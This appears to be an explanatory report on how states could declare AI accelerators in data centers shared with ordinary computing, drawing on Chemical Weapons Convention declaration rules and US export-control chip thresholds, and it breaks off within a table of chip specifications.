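# Declaring Data Centers That Host Both AI and Other Computing

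## What a declaration is, and how data centers come to be shared

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has, how much it has and where it keeps it. The state submits the declaration to the other parties to an agreement or to an inspectorate, which receives and checks declarations. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would probably ask states to declare their computing power. The most capable AI models run on thousands of accelerators, which are chips that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. An inspector can visit a room full of accelerators and count them, whereas a trained model is a file that fits on a few disks. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists computing power among the most promising things to check, partly because the most advanced AI cannot do without it.

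Accelerators are harder to count in a mixed-use data center, where they share buildings, power or networks with ordinary computing such as payroll, web hosting, file storage and hospital records. A state that wants to declare the AI computing in such a place has to decide which part of the building it is declaring and whose information it is relying on. It also has to let inspectors check the declaration without showing them private data, such as a bank's customer files.

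### True, and complete

A declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to check, though it doesn't prove anything by itself. If a state declares 4,000 accelerators at a certain address, inspectors can go there and count them.

They then have to check whether the declaration is true and whether it is complete. A visit can often settle whether it is true. Completeness is much harder to check, because counting chips at the declared addresses can't rule out undeclared chips somewhere else.

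Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) built a framework around these two problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapting to chips a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Organizations that own or use large amounts of AI computing would confidentially report which large clusters they own and what they do with them. A cluster is a set of chips under one controller, and a data center houses one or more clusters. Under this system, a state could cheat in four ways, and inspectors need a way to counter each.

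- **A bad account of declared use.** The owner reports the chips and reports a job, but the job was really something else, or it was as described and broke the rules anyway. This covers jobs that supposedly have nothing to do with AI.
- **Unreported use of declared chips.** The owner reports the chips but leaves some of the work they did out of the log.
- **Undeclared chips inside a known data center.** Inspectors know the building, and perhaps visit it, but the declaration omits some of the accelerators in it.
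- **An undeclared site.** The chips stand in a facility of their own that inspectors have never heard of.

Mixed-use buildings matter most when the concern is undeclared chips inside a known data center. Anyone building a secret site has to hide its construction and power supply, but if they hide a row of accelerators in a working commercial data center, the building's ordinary business already explains both.

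Baker and colleagues point out that a state intent on cheating will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would detect a false account of use 90% of the time, unreported use 80% of the time and a secret site 70% of the time, but an unlisted room in a known building only 20% of the time. They would then catch such a state about 20% of the time, and better satellite pictures of remote sites would not change that figure.

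Cheating a little in several places at once complicates this. If the rules apply at 4,000 chips, a state might hide 3,000 in a known building and divert unreported time on another 3,000 declared chips. Each violation is below the limit, but the total of 6,000 is well above it. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit, which here would be 2,000 chips.

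The framework covers only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months, because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on modest business systems and eventually on consumer hardware. Of its two kinds of report, those on use are more sensitive than those on ownership. They would contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues would share them only through technology that lets an inspector run a test without seeing the contents. Ownership reports still carry some risk, because a hostile state could treat a list of data centers as a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same worry.

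To find chips that a declaration leaves out, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose starting with self-reports, sending inspectors to count the chips, and installing cameras to check that the chips stay in place. They also argue for tracking chips more than buildings. Few companies make advanced accelerators, so the supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while a covert data center may be hard to spot. The argument is stronger for shared data centers, where an observer can easily see the building but learns very little from it. If shipping records show 5,000 accelerators sent to an address whose declaration lists 4,000, inspectors have a reason to ask about the difference.

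Scher and Thiergart consider exempting sites with only a few AI chips, which would spare many ordinary data centers. They conclude, however, that inspectors may have to watch even relatively small data centers when the opponent has a government's resources. Developers are getting better at training one model across several locations, and a state evading a ban could split a forbidden training run among sites of, say, 5,000 chips each.

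### Where the diplomacy stood in late 2026

No agreement in force requires any state to declare its AI chips, but researchers have drafted agreements that would lead to such a requirement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training until development could proceed safely.

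The two governments were still a long way from that. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed. But according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides did agree on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

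Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the official Chinese summary had only one line on the subject (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Neither Trump's remark nor the reported agreement covers computing power. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, describes verification methods that vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

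### Inside the building

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the accelerator usually used as the standard of comparison. Manufacturers commonly put eight of them in one server, a computer with no screen or keyboard that is used over a network. Servers are mounted in racks, which are steel cabinets about as tall as a person. Rows of racks fill a data hall, a large room with its own power and cooling. Where several companies share a hall, the operator may enclose a group of racks in a cage made of steel mesh with a locked door.

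Companies can rent a rack, a cage, a hall, or the whole building, and these arrangements aren't visible from outside. A storage company and an AI company can have racks in the same building, and those racks often draw power from the same substation.

### Three kinds of sharing

People use "shared data center" for arrangements that have little in common. These raise different difficulties for a declaration, so it helps to give each its own name.

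In *colocation*, tenants share a building, and each rents space for machines it owns. *Activating the Colo Model*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator supplies power, cooling, physical security and network connections, and the tenant keeps control of its equipment. Electricity is central to the contract, which sets how much power the operator will deliver to the tenant's equipment and whether the tenant pays for the capacity it reserves or for what it uses. The contract may also limit how densely the tenant can pack its machines in future. Tenants pay separately for cross-connects, which are cables linking their equipment to a telecom carrier or to another tenant in the building.

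Ownership stays split between the operator and the tenant. Morgan Lewis advises them to agree in advance what happens to expensive GPUs if either goes bankrupt, for example so that a failed operator's creditors cannot claim a tenant's servers. An operator may therefore legally own none of the accelerators in its building, though that does not settle how much it knows about them.

In *cloud rental*, customers share machines. A cloud provider owns the servers and sells time on them to remote customers, who may not know which city the servers are in. The same accelerator can run a drug company's work in the morning and a chatbot company's in the afternoon. An inspector who counts the chips will get the same correct number both times, but the count will not show who used the chips or for what.

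*Mixed workloads* are different kinds of computing jobs, such as training a model, answering users' queries or simulating weather, that a single owner runs on the same chips. A research institute might run a climate simulation on its accelerators during the week and train a model on them at the weekend. Only the software changes between these jobs, so an inspector can't use a physical barrier or a customer list to tell them apart.

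Judged by the framework of Baker and colleagues, each arrangement makes a different kind of cheating easier. Colocation offers places to put undeclared chips, since inspectors may have no right to open every locked cage. With cloud rental, the main danger is unreported use, because a log of thousands of short jobs for hundreds of customers can have many gaps. Mixed workloads make it easier to give a false account of use, because an owner can report AI work as simulation when the same chips run both. A rule that works for one arrangement may therefore do nothing for the others. For instance, fencing off the AI racks is a sensible response to colocation, but it doesn't help when an institute switches the same chips between programs.

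### The chain of tenancy

The arrangements also stack on top of each other. A full chain has five links.

1. The landlord owns the land and the shell of the building.
2. The operator runs the building: power, cooling, guards, cables.
3. The hardware owner has machines in it. In colocation this is the tenant.
4. The cloud customer rents time on those machines.
5. The end user uses whatever the cloud customer has made, perhaps a chatbot or a translation service.

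One company can hold several links. A large technology firm may own the land, run the building, own the chips and train its own models on them, in which case whoever prepares the declaration needs to consult only that firm. In other cases, five unrelated companies hold the five links, and each has a contract only with its neighbors. The landlord may then not know who the cloud customer is, and the end user may know only the company whose name is on the app.

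The links in this chain can be in different countries. For example, a Chinese customer can remotely use chips that never enter China. The US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced AI chips in November 2026, and AsiaOne reported that the measures extended to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

A treaty requiring each state to declare the chips on its own territory would record such a cluster under the host country. The location would be correct, but the record would miss what the Commerce Department was worried about. Baker and colleagues see the same difficulty for a treaty, because any country that hosts large amounts of AI computing could rent it to a party to the agreement. They conclude that an agreement needs commitments from the hosts as well as from the states whose AI developers it aims to restrain.

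### An invented building

Data centers rarely publish a list of their tenants, so the building described here and its tenants are invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. The building has 40 megawatts of computing equipment. One company operates it, and the tenants bring their own machines.

A bank and a storage firm rent a lot of space but have no accelerators. A hospital and two small firms each have one server with eight H100s. A national weather service runs simulations on 512 H100s. A film studio renders its pictures on 600 workstation graphics cards, which are similar to the chips that AI companies buy but cheaper. A cloud company owns 4,096 H100s and rents them out by the hour.

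The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server around it.

| Tenant | H100s | Power for the H100s (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 | 0 |
| Storage firm | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | 8 | 11.2 |
| Two small firms | 16 | 22.4 |
| Weather service | 512 | 716.8 |
| Film studio (600 workstation cards) | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company | 4,096 | 5,734.4 |
| **Whole building** | **4,632** | **6,484.8** |

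The H100s together draw about 6.5 megawatts, or 16% of the total. The rest goes to ordinary servers, disks, network equipment and the film studio's cards. The size of the building's electricity supply is therefore a poor guide to the AI computing in it, because a 40-megawatt building could hold no accelerators, these 4,632, or several times as many. Baker and colleagues give electricity's many other uses as a reason to keep accounts of chips instead.

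All three kinds of sharing occur here. The eight tenants are colocated. The cloud company's customers are renting, and some may have customers of their own. The weather service has only simulations to report today, but it could train a forecasting model on the same 512 chips tomorrow without changing the hardware.

The accelerators are also unevenly spread. The cloud company has 88% of the H100s, while the hospital and the two small firms together have half of one percent. Those three are most of the five tenants with H100s, so if a rule covered every owner, most of the paperwork would cover only 24 chips. But the cloud company's 4,096 chips are close to the 5,000 that Scher and Thiergart give as an example of a site that could contribute to a covert, distributed training run. A treaty could not safely ignore this building just because it is mostly used for bank records and backups.

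The building could also hold more accelerators without looking any different from outside. The equipment other than H100s uses about 33.5 megawatts. If a tenant with ordinary servers quietly gave a tenth of that power to accelerators, it could run about 2,400 more H100s, increasing the building's total by about half. Halls designed for disks may not be able to cool them, and the tenant's contract may forbid such dense equipment. But inspectors who saw only the cloud company's cages could not tell whether the tenant had installed them.

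## How the Chemical Weapons Convention declares ordinary commercial plants

Governments have dealt with mixed-use sites before, in the chemical industry. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. A factory may make a few tonnes of it each spring and use the same reactors to make detergents for the rest of the year. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets such factories operate. Each member state must declare them every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and must admit its inspectors. Companies report to an office of their own government, the National Authority, which compiles the state's declaration.

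### Three schedules and a fourth class

The Convention sorts the chemicals that worry it least and most into three lists, or schedules, and treats each differently.

Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons, such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard, and their closest precursors. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives "little or no peaceful purpose" as a criterion for toxic chemicals on this list. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack. Few states make these chemicals. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 that plan to produce them in 2026.

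Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Part A lists toxic chemicals, including BZ, a drug marked with an asterisk that incapacitates people in tiny doses. Part B lists precursors such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene and triethanolamine. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Triethanolamine is an ingredient of shampoo and a precursor of nitrogen mustard.

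The Convention also covers factories that make none of the chemicals listed in its schedules, which it calls "other chemical production facilities". These factories synthesize discrete organic chemicals, which are, roughly, carbon compounds with a definite structure. States declare them because the reactors and staff that produce a pesticide might also be able to produce an ingredient of a weapon. The production threshold for declaration is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because those elements occur in classic agents such as sarin (phosphorus and fluorine) and VX (phosphorus and sulfur).

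Some large producers fall outside this class. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a guide for the officials who fill in the forms, a site that makes only hydrocarbons or only explosives is exempt. Polymers don't count toward the total, but a plastics factory may still have to report if it makes the starting material on site.

This fourth class is the closest match for a data center full of accelerators that has never trained a large model. But whether a plant must be declared depends on its output last year, which is only a proxy for what it could produce. A plant with enormous reactors that stood idle all year would not have to be declared under this class.

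### How much triggers a declaration, and how much an inspection

The Convention generally sets two thresholds. A state must declare a site above the lower one, and the OPCW may choose a site above the higher one for a routine inspection. The declaration figures below come from the OPCW's handbook, and the inspection figures come from the Convention's Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's detailed rules.

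| Class | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A, with asterisk | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, Part A, other chemicals | Amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, Part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes across the site |
| Other facilities, all organic chemicals together | Solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
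| Other facilities, one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold, so the OPCW receives declarations for many sites that it has no routine right to inspect. For ordinary organic chemicals, the two thresholds are the same.

The thresholds also apply to different activities. A site can reach a Schedule 2 threshold by producing the chemical, processing it (purifying or diluting it, for example) or consuming it to make something else. Only production counts for Schedule 3 and for the other facilities. A trading firm that only imports and exports a Schedule 2 chemical has no plant site to declare, though its shipments go into the national totals.

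Under Schedule 2, a state must declare a site that crossed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to cross it in the next one. For Schedule 3, the look-back period is only one year. The longer period makes it harder for a company to avoid being declared by pausing production for a season.

### Mixtures

Many of these chemicals leave the factory diluted, and applying the thresholds literally would require declarations for many harmless products. Member states therefore agreed on concentration limits. A mixture needs no declaration if it contains 30% or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical, or 1% or less of a Schedule 2A chemical. Between 1% and 10% of a Schedule 2A chemical, a site is exempt only if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for BZ and one tonne for the other Schedule 2A chemicals. Organic chemicals outside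 the schedules have no exemption for dilution.

If a solution's concentration is above the limit, companies count only the weight of the chemical in it. In the OPCW's example, a site that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65% solution should report 7.80 tonnes.

Under these rules, a firm can be exempt even though it uses more of a chemical than a firm that must declare. A firm that consumes 40 tonnes of a 25% thiodiglycol solution has used ten tonnes of the chemical and declares none of it, while a firm that consumes four tonnes of a 35% solution has used only 1.4 tonnes and must declare. The rule is tolerable because recovering a pure chemical from a weak mixture takes work.

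Accelerators, by contrast, compute just as well when they share a building with disks. In the hypothetical building, the 4,632 H100s draw 16% of the power, so applying the 30% rule to electricity would leave all of them out of the declaration. An exemption for data centers should therefore depend on the number of accelerators, not on their share of the site.

### Plant sites, plants and units

Once a state knows that a chemical is declarable, it has to decide how much of the surrounding factory to declare. The Convention defines three nested levels. A unit is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a "relatively self-contained" area, structure or building with one or more units and the rooms that serve them. A plant site is a local group of plants under one operational control and their shared facilities, such as offices, laboratories, warehouses and waste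 treatment.

The definitions leave a good deal open, and companies got them wrong often enough that the US Commerce Department published advice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Companies often declared only the reactors that handle the listed chemical. The Bureau explains that in a multipurpose building, the plant is generally the whole building, including reactors that never touch that chemical. Companies also wrongly included a central warehouse in the plant because the chemical passed through it. This gives inspectors freer access to the warehouse, since their access is less restricted inside a Schedule 2 or 3 plant than in the rest of the site.

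The boundary of a plant site does not have to follow the fence. A large complex can contain several plant sites, separated by who has operational control. The Convention has no criteria for deciding who has that control, so the Bureau provides some. Under these, the operator is probably whoever is responsible for the budget, profits and costs, and production planning. The operator may not be the owner, and in a big company it may be a single business group, such as the agrochemicals division.

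Under the Bureau's method, the company first identifies the plant that contains the declared unit, then goes up its organization chart to the level that controls budget and production. It lists every plant under that level in the same place, whether declared or not, and adds the shared facilities that support any of those plants.

Companies have an incentive to choose too low a level, because a small plant site reveals less. The Bureau gives the example of a complex with four business groups that declares 20 plant sites. Such a company would struggle to justify the boundaries to inspectors and might face separate inspections at all 20.

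Tenants are the closest parallel to a shared data center. The Bureau describes business units that operate on someone else's complex, or that deal with their neighbors only by contract. These units are not part of the neighbor's plant site, even when the same parent company owns both, because a different operator controls them. A tenant whose own output crosses a threshold would therefore have to declare its own plant site. The rule for shared facilities is looser. A wastewater works can belong to the declared plant site even if the declared plant's operator has no control over it, so two plant sites on one complex could both include the same works.

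This is American guidance, and other governments may set the boundaries differently. But it shows that a workable declaration can cover just one company's part of a shared complex.

### A multipurpose plant on paper

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. Several companies share an industrial complex, where one firm's detergents group runs two buildings. Building 1 contains reactors that combine ethylene oxide with other chemicals, and its output has been steady for years. Building 2 blends finished ingredients. A paint company rents a third building, and the landlord runs a wastewater works for the whole complex.

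The plant is all of Building 1. The plant site consists of Buildings 1 and 2, which are under one operational control, and the wastewater works. The paint company is outside the plant site.

| Made in Building 1 last year | Tonnes | Declare? | Inspection possible on this ground? | Forms for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2B) | 6 | Yes, above 1 | No, below 10 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.3.1, 2.3.2, 2.4 |
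| Triethanolamine (Schedule 3) | 150 | Yes, above 30 | No, below 200 | 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 |
| Organic chemicals on no schedule | 900 | Yes, above 200 | Yes, above 200 | 4.1 |

The same building therefore appears in three declarations. The OPCW calls it a mixed plant and recommends using one site code on all the forms, so that OPCW staff can see that the three entries describe one place. The factory is subject to routine inspection because of its 900 tonnes of unlisted products, not because of the two listed chemicals.

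The company has to give less detail as the perceived danger of the chemical falls. For thiodiglycol, it reports its output to three significant figures. The Verification Annex also requires it to state the plant's production capacity and whether the plant is dedicated to the declared activity or multipurpose. The company declares this plant multipurpose, so the OPCW knows that the reactors do other work for most of the year. For triethanolamine, the company picks a range instead of giving an exact amount. For the other 900 tonnes, it gives a range and codes for broad product groups, and it need not name the chemicals.

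Each field has a space for one of three confidentiality levels, from "restricted" to "highly protected". If a company leaves the space blank, the OPCW normally treats the entry as unclassified, so an oversight can expose a trade secret.

The state reports each year's activity within 90 days after the year ends. It reports planned Schedule 2 and 3 activity at least 60 days before the new year begins. For Schedule 2, it also gives the expected timing, preferably to within three months. If plans change, it must send an update at least five days before the new activity starts.

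Suppose that in August the detergents group accepts a second order for thiodiglycol, which will raise the year's output from 6 tonnes to 12. The state has to report the increase before production begins, which is feasible because a chemical company usually knows about a large order weeks ahead. The new total also exceeds the ten-tonne threshold, so the OPCW can inspect the plant as a Schedule 2 site and ask what happened to the thiodiglycol.

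### Declarations and inspections in practice

According to the OPCW, 90 states had activities to declare for 2024, and 21 of them filed after the deadline of 31 March 2025. Kuwait filed a year late, on 30 March 2026. Far fewer states, 37, declared planned activity for 2026 at Schedule 2 or 3 plant sites, which handle more sensitive chemicals. These figures are numbers of states, each of which may have one site or many.

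In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. The other 130, almost two-thirds, were at other chemical production facilities, which are factories whose declared products are on no schedule.

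The number of inspections was higher before the COVID-19 pandemic, at 241 a year, according to India's statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), which urges the OPCW to return to that level. In the budget decision of OPCW (2025), member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The decision also set aside about €33 million for all verification in 2026, 40% of total spending. By March 2026 the Director-General was warning that travel costs, security conditions and restrictions in some countries might prevent the OPCW from completing all 210 inspections.

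In November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organization was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its contributions (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). She said planned operations would have to stop from 1 December unless the overdue contributions arrived, according to the Russian state news outlet Sputnik (2026, *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作*). An AI agreement that relied on yearly visits would have the same weakness, because one large member could disrupt the visits by not paying.

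Much of the trouble with declarations has been clerical. Firms that only blend pesticides have declared themselves as producers, and inspectors have traveled to sites that had nothing to inspect. Some National Authorities left closed factories off their yearly updates, thinking this would remove them from the list, but the OPCW took the omissions to mean that nothing had changed, which led to more wasted visits. The OPCW asked states to replace the whole list every year, and they now do so for an average of 99% of other chemical production facilities. A register of data centers would need full yearly replacement from the start, because tenants can leave a building far more easily than a chemical plant can move.

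Trade figures have been a more persistent problem. The OPCW compares the exports one state declares with the imports another declares, and the figures often differ. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January may be counted in different years. The two states may also apply different rules for mixtures, or a clerk may confuse units of weight. Comparing shipping records with declared accelerators would reveal discrepancies too. The chemical record suggests that many will have mundane explanations, but that someone will still have to investigate them. Serial numbers would help because they distinguish accelerators of the same model, whereas two drums of triethanolamine may be chemically identical.

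None of this paperwork reveals what a state deliberately leaves out. Since 2014, OPCW staff have identified 26 issues with Syria's declarations, and by March 2026 they had resolved only seven. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the former government's weapons program. Because the program was military, the case is weak evidence of how honestly commercial firms report, but it shows how long a false declaration can go uncorrected when the government that submitted it controls access to the country.

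### Comparing a chemical plant with a data center

The comparison is strongest for multipurpose equipment. Building 1 can make a shampoo ingredient or a weapons precursor, and the weather service's H100s can likewise run weather models or AI. Either owner may have an innocent purpose today and a different one next year, so declaring only current use would miss what the equipment can do. The Convention therefore requires the whole multipurpose plant to be declared, including idle reactors, and has an additional class for factories with no listed product. Both rules also suit accelerators that their owner uses for something other than AI.

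Evidence of past use is much weaker for chips than for chemical plants. A plant that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol has to buy matching raw materials, and residues remain in its pipes and drains. OPCW reported that samples its inspectors took in Syria in November 2025, eleven months after the government that ran the chemical weapons program fell, still contained signs of nerve agents. An accelerator looks the same after a training run as before, and the next job overwrites its memory. The remaining evidence is mostly logs, electricity readings and perhaps network traffic records, which the company under inspection usually keeps itself.

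Chips are easier to track physically than chemicals. Once customers use up thiodiglycol, an inspector can follow only the paperwork. Accelerators that an inspector counted in January should still be in their racks in December, or the owner should be able to show where they went.

Data centers can also change what they do much faster than chemical plants. Switching a reactor from one product to another usually means draining and cleaning it, so requiring five days' notice of a change is reasonable. The cloud company in the invented building has 512 servers with eight H100s each. If it rented every server by the hour, it would start 12,288 jobs a day and more than 61,000 during the Convention's five-day notice period. No government could declare those in advance. It could declare slower changes, such as the arrival of another thousand chips or a contract that reserves half the servers for one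 customer for three months.

The Convention's unit of measurement, tonnes per year, also needs rethinking for data centers. The equivalent for computing would be chip-hours per year. The weather service's 512 H100s, running without a break, would provide about 4.5 million chip-hours in a year, and the cloud company's 4,096 could provide as many in 46 days. A yearly limit on use would treat the two the same, although the larger cluster could finish the same training run in roughly an eighth of the time. Inspectors would also have to trust the usage logs to apply such a limit. A threshold based on capacity avoids both problems because it requires only the number and type of chips.

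Declaring capacity also covers idle equipment. If a treaty copied the output rule for other chemical production facilities, a data center that ran no AI last year would report nothing, however many accelerators it had. Accelerators still in their crates would also go undeclared, just as a firm that only trades in Schedule 2 chemicals has no plant site to declare. Crated accelerators may be a few weeks from use, so an AI declaration would have to include warehouses.

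The operational control test works well for colocation. The operator of the hypothetical building is in the same position as the landlord at the chemical complex. Under the Bureau's test, the building would contain eight separately controlled operations, five of them with H100s, and the cloud company's declaration would not cover the bank just because the bank rents the room next door.

The test does not fit cloud rental well. A chemical firm normally controls its budget, its equipment and what the equipment makes, but a cloud company controls only the budget and the machines, and its customers decide what the machines do. Even a factory that produces to another company's order has to buy the ingredients and run the reaction, so it knows what it has made. A cloud company can rent out 4,096 accelerators for a month without knowing what its customer computed.

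## Which chips count as AI compute

Ordinary processors, graphics cards and accelerators all do the same kinds of arithmetic and differ mainly in speed, so no test can settle whether a chip is an AI chip in the way a chemical test can settle whether a drum contains thiodiglycol. A treaty therefore has to choose whether to define declarable chips by what their makers designed or sold them for, by what they can do, or by what their owners use them for.

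### Design, capability and use

A *design test* covers chips that their makers built or marketed for AI. It is easy to apply because an inspector can read the model number on a server and look it up on a list, without learning anything about the owner's business. The list would be fairly short because so few companies make these chips. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to exclude many data centers in roughly this way, by naming certain chips as AI chips, as US export controls do.

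Chipmakers choose how to label their products, so a definition based on labels could miss chips that can do AI work. NVIDIA uses the same chip design, the AD102, in the RTX 4090 for gamers, the RTX 6000 Ada for workstations and the L40S for data centers. All three can train and run AI models, but a list of AI chips might include only the L40S. A government that controlled a chipmaker could even have it sell AI accelerators as graphics cards.

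A *capability test* covers every chip above a set performance threshold. Any chip that can do the arithmetic for training a model can contribute to the training, whatever its maker calls it. But ordinary chips keep getting faster, so a threshold that only AI chips reach today may cover office servers in a few years unless someone keeps raising it. Chipmakers also design products to fall just below the threshold. After US rules restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China in 2023, NVIDIA released the RTX 4090 D for that market, with about 11% less performance.

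A *use test* covers chips that are doing AI work. It fits the purpose of a treaty best, since a treaty has no need to restrict chips that are forecasting the weather, and American law already contains one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the November 2026 controls on chips in data centers that rent to Chinese companies. These controls do not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because the Bureau thinks they pose less of a threat.

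Counting chips by their use is difficult because that use can change soon after a state submits its declaration, and a cloud company may not know what its customers are computing. It also requires a definition of AI. For example, the Bureau had to exempt recommender systems by name because they are a form of machine learning.

### Counting operations

A capability test needs a unit. US export law uses Total Processing Performance, or TPP. Most of the work in training or running a neural network consists of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula is:

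TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The formula multiplies by 2 because engineers count the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-accumulate as separate operations. An H100 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, or 989 trillion operations. Multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 15,824.

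The bit length is the amount of memory each number takes up. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and a chip can often handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 times 8 is again about 15,800. Without the bit length in the formula, a company could double or halve its declared capacity by choosing a different line of the datasheet.

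NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers as well, but this figure assumes that the chip can skip numbers known to be zero, and the TPP formula doesn't count that speedup. The H100 also comes in more than one version, and the 989 figure is for the SXM version, which plugs into a special server board. The original version for ordinary PCIe slots does 756 trillion operations per second, so 512 of those have the computing power of only 391 SXM chips. A declaration should give the exact model as well as the number of chips.

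Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its value in H100-equivalents. The RTX 6000 Ada, for example, has a TPP of 5,828, so it counts as 0.37 of an H100. This unit is practical because US exporters already have to calculate TPP. Anyone seeking a license for AI chips must state the total TPP of each item, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them.

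A limit based on TPP alone would be easy to evade. A designer could split the H100's design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,956, and sell four times as many. US law therefore also uses *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The H100 covers 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. Each quarter-size chip would have the same density, because it has a quarter of the performance on a quarter of the area.

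### The American definition

The United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022, using criteria that included the speed of the connections between chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. A year later the government replaced the criteria with two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

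The thresholds below are from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip that meets the criteria in any one row falls under the controls.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a, first route | 4,800 or more | Any |
| .a, second route | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b, first route | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
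| .b, second route | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The Bureau amended the surrounding rules in November 2026. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no new performance thresholds among the main changes.

The definition depends on what a chip is designed and marketed for, as well as on its performance. If the maker doesn't design or market a chip for data centers, the controls apply only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and even then the exporter may qualify for an exception to the license requirement. The definition therefore excludes NVIDIA's RTX A6000, an older workstation card with a TPP of about 2,477. That may be reasonable for exports, where the concern is mostly bulk sales to data centers. It suits a declaration less well, because a buyer can put 600 workstation cards in a data center.

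A company that manufactures chips for others may not know what a customer's design can do, or may not trust the customer's datasheet. The Bureau makes manufacturers presume that a logic chip from the 16/14-nanometer generation or later is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. One way is to show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). A manufacturer can estimate the count from the chip's area.

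The November rule left some designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they are based. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, then reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that the rule threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Inspectors who relied on a similar presumption would spend much of their time on phone chips.

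### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip also has to store a model and move its data. The chips below are all data center accelerators. The figures are the peaks published by their makers, with arithmetic in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic | 64-bit arithmetic | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 989 | 67 | 80 | 3,350 |
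| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 1 | 96 | 4,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 95.7 | 128 | 3,277 |

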